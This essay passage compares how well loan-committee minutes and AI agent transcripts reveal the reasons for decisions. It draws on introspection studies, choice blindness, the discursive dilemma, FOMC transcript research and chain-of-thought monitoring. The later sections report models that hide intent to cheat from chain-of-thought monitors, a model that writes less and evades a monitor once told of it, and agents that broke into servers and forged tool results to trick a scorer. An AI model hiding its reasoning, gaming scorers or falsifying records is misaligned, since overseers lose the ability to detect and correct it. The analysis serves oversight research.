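So even a committee with an unusually full record kept one of its most important decisions out of it. The same could happen in an AI organization, and a nearly complete log offers little reassurance if the decisive exchange is missing.

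ExComm is an extreme case because its members had reputations to protect and a secret to keep. Members of a loan committee have less reason to lie about a decision on a bakery's loan, but they are also less likely to remember it.

### Whether people know why they decided

Even an honest committee member with a good memory can be wrong about his own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described experiments in which they changed one thing about a situation, measured its effect, and asked people whether it had influenced them. Researchers use the same logic when they plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful.

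In the most famous experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical, was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found an effect of position.

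Another experiment is closer to what a loan committee does. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold and rigid in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said that these had made them like him less. But his appearance and accent were the same in both versions, so their dislike of him had made these seem irritating. A committee member who dislikes a bakery's owner might likewise find her accounts careless and believe that the accounts caused his dislike.

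People also named influences that had no detectable effect. When a power saw ran outside the room during a film, 55% of viewers said the noise had lowered their ratings, but it had made no detectable difference. Committee members can therefore give an investigator false reasons as well as leave out real ones.

Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They also admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that others may have been right that something else mattered more. Early critics complained that the two had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study doesn't discredit introspection about deciding, because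 participants were asked about the causes of that process rather than the process itself. But anyone investigating a decision needs to know about those causes too.

The best recent evidence is more favourable to people's accounts of their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They worked out from the choices how much weight each person gave each feature, then compared this with the person's own report. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

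About half the people in the home studies had looked at only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and could earn a bonus for working out the weights behind them, but they did clearly worse than the person who had made the choices. This is good evidence that committee members can tell an investigator something the investigator couldn't learn from their voting record.

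The two sets of results are compatible if people know roughly how they weighed the facts they considered but not what else affected them. In that case, a member of the first bank's committee could say fairly accurately whether she cared more about income or collateral, but might be wrong about whether the owner's accent had mattered. These studies didn't test real committees. Morris and colleagues also told people beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing and asked them about it soon afterwards, whereas an inquiry may begin months after the decision.

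### Defending a choice that someone else swapped

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it.

Most people explained the wrong face. Some gave reasons that could only be about the photograph in their hand, while others praised something that only the original face had, such as a smile. On average, independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices, so an interviewer would have had trouble telling them apart. Johansson and colleagues named this *choice blindness*. Researchers have since studied it in consumer choices and in moral and political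 attitudes, according to Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*

"Blindness" may be the wrong word. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues suspected that many people notice the swap but don't say so (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025). They ran a computer version of the experiment, measured participants' pupil size, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs.

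| | Johansson and colleagues | Grassi and colleagues, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 120 | 41 |
| Swapped choices per person | 3 of 15 | 8 of 30 |
| Swaps that people mentioned at the time | 13% | 56% |
| Swaps that people mentioned then or identified later | At most 26% | 92% |

Pupils widened after a swap even when the person said nothing about it. Ten of the 41 people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, but afterwards they identified almost seven of the eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choosing them anyway.

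The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because a computer error is easier to suspect than a sleight of hand and eight swaps are easier to notice than three. But the later result raises a different problem for anyone investigating a committee, because some people will knowingly defend a choice that isn't theirs if they think the situation calls for it. A member who voted against a decision, or hardly thought about it, may do the same when an outsider asks him to explain the minutes.

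Better questions can help. In another replication, people without help missed most of the swaps, but those who described how they had chosen, guided by an expert interviewer, noticed 80% of them. An inquiry could interview committee members in a similar way, though memories of a meeting fade.

### A majority for the decision and none for its reasons

Even if an investigator overcomes all these problems and learns exactly what each member thought, there may be no reason for the decision that a majority shared. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

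Suppose a committee of three is considering a loan to a garage. The committee's policy is to refuse the loan if the garage's income is unreliable or its collateral is inadequate, and to approve it otherwise.

| Member | Is the income unreliable? | Is the collateral inadequate? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Ben | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Cara | No | No | Approve |
| Majority | No, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 | Refuse, 2 to 1 |

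Every member has followed the policy. The committee refuses the loan by two votes to one, although a majority thinks the income is reliable and a majority thinks the collateral is adequate. If the minutes give unreliable income as the reason, two of the three members disagree with it, and if they also list inadequate collateral, no member agrees with both reasons.

The result also depends on how the chair runs the vote. If she asks the members to vote on each ground separately and then applies the policy, the garage gets its loan. So a different voting procedure would have changed the decision, though no member would think of the procedure as a reason for it.

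Each member can answer the two questions in four ways, so three members can answer them in 64 ways. The dilemma arises in six of these, when one member objects only to the income, another only to the collateral, and the third to neither. If all 64 were equally likely, it would happen about 9% of the time, but members influence one another, which can make it rarer or more common. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no way of combining votes can always avoid such inconsistencies if it meets a few modest conditions, such as treating all members equally.

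In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction that five of its nine justices would have upheld on their own views of the whole case. One majority held that an informant had coerced the defendant's confession, and another held that using it at the trial had not been harmless. Justice Anthony Kennedy didn't believe there had been any coercion, but he accepted the majority's finding on that point, and his vote then helped to overturn the conviction. Lawyers can reconstruct this because the justices publish signed opinions on each question, whereas a loan committee's minutes might give only the final vote.

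The dilemma applies equally to agents that vote. Three agents could fill in the same table, and reading every word they wrote wouldn't reveal a shared reason, because there wouldn't be one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested a safeguard in which a system acts only if ten copies of a model recommend the same plan, but the copies could recommend it for different reasons.

If each agent stated its view on each ground, the transcript would at least show what had happened. Copies of one model would probably disagree less often than three people, so the dilemma might be rarer among them. A bank can avoid the problem by having a lead agent weigh the arguments and decide alone, as the second bank does. A human committee can also leave the decision to its chair, but voting then serves little purpose.

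### Is it fair to ask more of machines?

If committees' reasons are this hard to recover, it may seem unfair to criticize AI systems because their decisions can't be explained. Zerilli and colleagues call such criticism a double standard and argue that the stakes should determine how much explanation we ask for, whether a person or a machine decides.

Much of their evidence is about judges, whose job includes explaining their decisions. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Prejudicial news coverage seems to affect judges about as much as it affects jurors. When a judge lists the factors behind a sentence and the weight of each, nobody can see how the judge arrived at the weights. Research by Bonezzi and colleagues, which Young (2022) summarizes, suggests that people are less bothered by this than by an opaque algorithm because they wrongly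 believe they understand how other people decide.

Zerilli and colleagues accept that committee members have to justify their views to one another, but they doubt that this produces good justifications. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies", even though this explains nothing. They also point out that it is unfair to compare a single machine with a group. Comparing a team of agents with a committee avoids this problem, because agents can question one another too, and they can do it in writing.

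Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend asking for more transparency from machines than from people. Both sides of the debate agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. People build algorithms and can examine and change their design, which they can't easily do with a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that machines can often be made more transparent, and that people are more responsible for what their machines decide than for what other people decide.

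Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people. In the language of beliefs and desires, the plane's control system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. An investigator learns little from that description, and needs to know that the system relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed.

They also argue that some algorithms have no reasons we could state in ordinary language. An image classifier may depend on a combination of pixels that matches no human concept. Following Dennett, they say we can credit a system with a belief only if doing so helps us predict what it will do.

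Agents that write in English can also fail Dennett's test, even though they look much easier to describe in terms of beliefs. In the replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack, what the model wrote about its target poorly predicted what it would do.

The argument from feasibility is the more useful one for AI organizations. A bank can store its agents' messages and replay some of their decisions, but it can't replay a committee's. That is a good reason to require the bank to do both, even if its transcripts are already more informative than minutes. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. Recording everything five loan officers say to one another, including their phone calls the night before, would be much more intrusive than logging five agents.

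### Questioning people and holding them responsible

After a meeting, an investigator can interview committee members separately, show one of them another's e-mail, and come back a month later with new questions. A court can compel them to testify and punish them for lying. An investigator can also restart a model from its transcript and question it, but its answers may not match its conduct, as happened with Mythos 5. People are inconsistent too, but an investigator has more ways to pressure them.

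A member who approves a bad loan can also lose her job, so she has a reason to make sure she can defend her decision. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist because people have motives to misbehave, and that machines have no such motives and so don't need penalties. That was reasonable for the algorithms of 2018, but it is much less convincing now that hundreds of agents have broken into a company's servers, mostly to find out how to trick a scorer. The people who deploy agents can be held to account, but they may know little about why the agents acted as they did.

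The last advantage is that investigators are human too. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people are no more transparent than AI systems, but argues that what we can't see in people is at least stable and much the same from one person to the next, because human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments. AI systems change quickly and come from different data and goals. Hill says we shouldn't trust a new kind of human with our decisions either if it varied that much.

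Someone who investigates a loan committee has a lifetime of experience with people, and can guess what the record leaves out, such as that a junior member deferred to the chair or that everyone was tired by the last item. Experience with one AI model may be little help in understanding the next. Mythos 5 and the newer Opus 5 behaved very differently when Anthropic replayed the same decision with each.

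But he may also share the members' mistakes about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments in which Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more witnesses. The participants insisted that the other witnesses hadn't influenced them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to other people and asked them to predict the results, those people also said that the number of witnesses would make no difference.

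## What being recorded does to deliberation

People may choose their words differently when they know someone will read them, and so may models. The comparison so far has left out this effect by treating a record as a copy, complete or partial, of what would have happened anyway. If the first bank taped its loan committee, it might get a complete record of a more guarded conversation than the members would otherwise have had.

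### A committee that learned it was on tape

The best evidence about people comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks all join its discussions, though only twelve of these 19 people can vote at any one time.

From the 1970s, Federal Reserve staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but kept nearly word-for-word transcripts in an archive. Most members found this out in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, warned that if members expected publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Federal Reserve soon agreed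 to publish the old transcripts after a delay of five years, and later did the same for new ones.

This gave economists a natural experiment. The same people doing the same job went from believing their words were private to knowing that anyone could read them five years later. The change was unexpected, and it came from politicians rather than from concern about how the members argued. If the members spoke differently afterwards, publication is a likely cause.

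### Less open disagreement

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) asked whether publication made members more reluctant to disagree. FOMC votes are usually close to unanimous, so Meade read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member accepted the chairman's proposal in discussion or argued for a higher or lower rate. Members voiced less disagreement after the change. In a 2004 version, they report the effect for opinions on both interest rates and the "bias", the committee's signal about where rates might go next.

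Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted voting members' disagreements in Meade's data, excluding 1993.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Votes against the chairman's proposal | 35 | 13 |
| Spoken disagreements with the proposal | 48 | 27 |
| Spoken disagreements by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Spoken disagreements by bank presidents | 31 | 22 |
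| Members who spoke against the proposal and then voted for it | 27 | 16 |

Members gave about 320 opinions in each period, and the share that disagreed fell from 15% to 8%. Swank and colleagues doubt that the later years were simply easier, since the committee changed rates ten times in those years and only five times in the earlier ones. But a simple count can't separate the effect of publication from that of new members joining.

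### Better preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with both problems more carefully. They followed the 19 people who were members in autumn 1993 over the four years before and the four years after. They measured how much time each member spent on each of 40 topics, using an algorithm that finds words that tend to occur together.

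They looked separately at two parts of each meeting. In the first, members described the state of the economy, usually after weeks of preparation. In the second, Greenspan said what he wanted to do about interest rates, and the others had to respond more or less on the spot.

In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30% more words after the change and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members were giving longer, more scripted speeches and arguing back and forth less.

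Some of this may have had other causes. After 1993, the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts for readability, which could have removed short interjections. Changes in the economy also changed the subjects that members had to discuss.

Hansen and colleagues therefore made a second comparison. Theories of reputation predict that publication will matter most to newcomers, because outsiders don't yet know how good they are. Editing and the economy, by contrast, should affect everyone at a meeting. So they tested whether newcomers changed more than veterans, using

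y = αᵢ + δₜ + η × E + φ × (T × E)

Here y measures something about what member i said at meeting t, such as how many numbers they used. αᵢ is that member's usual level, δₜ is the effect of whatever influenced everyone at that meeting, and E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve. T is 1 after the change and 0 before it. φ is how much the effect of a year's experience changed once members expected publication.

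For numbers in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience, a newcomer therefore used 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 more numbers per meeting as a result of the change, which is about half the earlier average of 8.3. The other results, for the same 20-year gap, were:

| Change in newcomers relative to veterans | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
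| Numbers used | 48% more | 78% more |
| Separate statements | No clear difference | 34% fewer |
| Questions | No clear difference | 52% fewer |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |

Newcomers came to meetings with more evidence and raised more subjects of their own, then said less once the chairman had announced his view. Hansen and colleagues call the better preparation *discipline* and the tendency to go along with the chairman *conformity*. When they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these differences, which suggests that newcomers' behavior wasn't already changing in these ways.

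The evidence for discipline is stronger than the evidence for conformity. Newcomers became more likely to go along with Greenspan, but only by 3.5%, and that figure is predicted from the topics they discussed. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's direct measure of disagreement in the same comparison, the difference between newcomers and veterans wasn't statistically significant.

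To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later took up the topics a member had raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including with Greenspan, so the researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. Newer research on the same episode also found a benefit, according to the headline of Central Banking's report, *Career concerns can lead to better FOMC voting*.

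Influence, good decisions and a good record are separate things. The extra figures help an outsider who wants to know why the committee set a certain rate. But the transcript leaves out any doubt that a newcomer decided not to mention, and the outsider can't tell that it ever existed. The transcripts from before 1993 may record more candid discussion. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) builds a new dataset from those for 1966 to 1990.

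### Why it can be harmful to watch an expert decide

In an earlier paper, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), Prat explains how publication could cause conformity. He distinguishes between seeing what an expert does and seeing how it turns out. In a version of his simplest example, a bank has an adviser who forecasts whether borrowers will get into trouble.

Half of all borrowers run into trouble. The bank's adviser is equally likely to be good or bad at his job, and doesn't know which he is. A good adviser always senses trouble when it is coming, but when it isn't, his impression is no better than a coin toss. A bad adviser's impression is always a coin toss. The adviser cares only about whether the bank thinks he is good.

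Suppose the bank finds out whether each forecast was right, but not what the forecast was. The adviser does best to report his honest impression, because it is more likely to be right than wrong and being right makes him look good. A good adviser is then right three-quarters of the time and a bad one half the time, for an average of five-eighths.

Now suppose the bank also sees the forecasts, and assumes they are honest. This is how likely it will think it is that the adviser is good:

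| | Trouble came | No trouble came |
|---|---|---|
| He forecast trouble | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| He forecast no trouble | 0 | 1/2 |

Forecasting trouble never makes the forecaster look worse than forecasting none, and it can make him look much better. He will therefore want to forecast trouble even when he senses none. The bank will realize this, so honest forecasting can't last. He ends up making the same forecast every time, so he is right only half the time and the bank learns nothing about the borrowers or him.

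Showing the forecasts is safe if neither is much more flattering than the other. In this example, honest forecasting becomes possible again if a good adviser raises false alarms about no more than a quarter of sound borrowers, because a forecast of no trouble can then also be a sign of skill.

The adviser's main reason not to bluff is that events may prove him wrong. Prat shows that the more likely the bank is to learn the outcome, the more of the advice it can safely see. He infers that advice should stay private until people can judge the results. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, releases working papers only once the government has carried out the decision. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay has a similar effect, since by then people can usually judge how a rate decision worked out.

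Seeing outcomes doesn't always help either. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that it can lead to worse decisions when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another. For example, an adviser who wants to be right as often as possible will recommend a loan that has a 70% chance of being repaid, even if a default would cost the bank ten times what it would earn from repayment.

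Prat's adviser is simpler than a real committee member. Hansen and colleagues point out that in other models, experts who know how good they are may exaggerate their differences from the group to look clever. So we can't tell from theory alone whether a recorded committee will become too agreeable or too showy. The evidence suggests that the FOMC became more agreeable.

### Moving the argument to another room

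Members who don't want to disagree on the record can also settle their differences before the meeting. In a model by Swank and colleagues, competent experts tend to reach the same view, so open disagreement makes everyone look less competent. If the public can read the formal discussion, members have a reason to argue beforehand and then agree in the formal meeting. If all of them attend the earlier meeting, the transcript of the formal one shows little beyond the decision. If only some attend, outsiders can still see how those members differ from the rest, but the decision may rest on less information.

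Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead to private conversations before meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later described such conversations in a memoir that Swank and colleagues quote. At first, the chairman visited the governors before each FOMC meeting to make sure he had the votes. Later, he used the governors' meeting the day before, which the bank presidents didn't attend. Meyer found the discussion there much more genuine than the prepared speeches that followed. The presidents' absence fits the table of disagreements, in which spoken disagreement fell by 71% among governors and by 29% among presidents.

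Meyer joined too late to say whether these conversations became more common after 1993. Hansen and colleagues found that their results became stronger when they left out the governors, so private talks in Washington can't explain most of what they measured. Most likely, publication made the formal discussion more scripted, and the governors also did some of their arguing elsewhere.

At the first bank, a member worried about the two failed cafés could phone the chair the night before the meeting, and taping the meeting would make such a call more tempting. Kennedy's advisers similarly agreed to trade away the missiles in Turkey when the recorder wasn't running. The second bank's agents have fewer ways to talk off the record if the bank logs every channel, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face did find outside services to communicate through.

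### How a reader can affect a model

A model has no career to protect, but recording can still change what it writes, in two ways.

The first effect happens during a run. The model's instructions may mention a monitor, or the model may guess that there is one. That information influences the model's output as any other input would. The weights stay the same, so the effect ends with the run.

Recording can also affect a model's deliberation through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for high scores. If part of the score depends on how the chain of thought looks, training will change how the model writes it. This change lasts, and it can show up even when the model has no sign that anyone is reading.

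Suppose that a model can solve a programming task honestly 30% of the time, and can always pass the tests by cheating. Passing earns 1 point, and a monitor takes away 0.8 points whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating. On average, the three possible strategies earn:

- 0.3 points for trying honestly
- 0.2 points for cheating and mentioning it
- 1 point for cheating without mentioning it

The penalty makes open cheating earn less reward than honesty. But silent cheating earns the most, so if the model ever tries it, training will reinforce it.

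Baker and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalized a model during training when a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but no longer revealed the intention, which made its written reasoning less useful to a reader.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, cites this experiment in a January 2026 brief as a reason to consider chain-of-thought monitoring fragile. It recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It also declines to recommend that companies publish the raw text, because outside readers would pressure them to tidy it up.

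That is a respectable argument for the policy that stops the second bank from reading its own agents' reasoning. The policy also means the bank has to trust the developer to read it on the bank's behalf.

The Forum's advice resembles Prat's, since both recommend rewarding results and being wary of rewarding whatever looks good. But a developer can read as much of the chain of thought as it likes while keeping what it reads from affecting the training score. A committee's audience can't do the same, because readers form an opinion of a member simply by reading. Even for a developer the separation is incomplete, because if it keeps rejecting models for what their reasoning reveals, it will tend to end up with models that reveal less.

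### How far models can control their own reasoning

In 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested how well 13 models could control their chains of thought. It used more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought.

The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but kept doing so. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer. In one small, openly published model, reinforcement learning cut this control more than tenfold. When OpenAI told the models that someone was monitoring them, their control rose slightly.

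OpenAI found these results reassuring, but it described the test as an early warning because it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low. Control was higher in the next models. On chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions only 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol about ten times as often, and GPT-6 Astra more than half the time. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the small model's had decreased.

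These tests measure what a model can do when asked. They don't show whether it would write differently just because it knew it had a reader.

### What Astra wrote when it knew about a monitor

OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to break into a decoy server and checking how often a monitor that saw only the chain of thought noticed. When nobody mentioned the monitor to Astra, the monitor caught every successful attack. When a short message told Astra about the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks, though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. In some cases Astra wrote no reasoning at all, even at the setting that allows the most reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

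Astra knew from the message that the monitor could see only its reasoning, whereas a bank's agents would more likely know that the bank logs everything. Astra also attacked only because OpenAI told it to, which may have made the monitor seem like part of the exercise.

OpenAI's test of deliberate wrong answers found no such effect. The monitor caught Astra about as often whether or not Astra knew its reasoning was being read, as long as nobody told it to evade detection. Knowing that its reasoning is being read sometimes makes Astra write less, but two tests are too few to show when this happens.

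Neither test looked for anything like the discipline effect. FOMC members prepared more once they expected people to read their transcripts, and a model that knew it was being monitored might also check its work more carefully or behave better. These tests can't show whether it would, because OpenAI had told Astra to misbehave in both.

Models also reason about their readers without being prompted to. In OpenAI's simulation, which continued real programming conversations, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI warns that good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model has reasoned about how someone will grade it.

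The clearest case outside a planned test is the Hugging Face attack, in which some agents forged tool results for a scorer they imagined but wrote candidly about the forgery in their chains of thought. Agents that expect a reader may therefore falsify one part of a record and leave another part honest. The honest part helps investigators, but they cannot count on there being one.

### Which effects people can measure and prevent

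It is much easier to measure how a model responds to being monitored than how a committee does. A tester can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times, with and without a message saying it is being monitored. Economists studying the Federal Open Market Committee had only 19 people and one event to study, the surprise discovery in 1993 that its meetings had been transcribed. They can't repeat the experiment because every new member now knows about the transcripts. The main complication with models is that they may suspect they are being monitored even without the message.

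This effect is harder to prevent. A bank can avoid mentioning the monitor to its agents, but it can't stop them from guessing that there is one. Asking for more candour may not work either. When OpenAI asked, Astra could make its reasoning harder to monitor but seemed unable to make it easier to monitor.

Training pressure is easier to prevent than to detect. The developer can prevent direct pressure by not scoring the chain of thought. But outsiders would struggle to detect it, because it produces reasoning that looks harmless. They would have to compare the reasoning with what the model did, or see how the developer scored the model in training.

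Committee members will care about their reputations whatever anyone does, but the people who run the committee can delay publication, as the Federal Reserve does, or leave out names, as British Cabinet minutes usually do. An investigator must then wait years for the record or work without knowing who said what.

OpenAI has committed to not directly optimizing the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. It also promised to publish controllability scores alongside monitorability scores for new frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It did so for Astra, even though the scores were bad. Outsiders can't check the commitment on optimization in the same way.

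When OpenAI released Astra, it also said it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* points out that the company didn't say how it would define the limit. The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation is even looser, because it allows other considerations to take priority. One of them is *process supervision*, in which the developer scores a model's individual reasoning steps. This may make models safer in other ways, but it can require the kind of training that the Forum otherwise advises against.

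These commitments mostly concern direct grading of the chain of thought, which OpenAI doesn't think explains the change in Astra. If OpenAI is right, a developer can keep these commitments and still produce a model that writes less in its chain of thought when it has information that someone will read it. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in control in future training runs, and whether monitors that read a model's activations could partly replace chain-of-thought monitoring.
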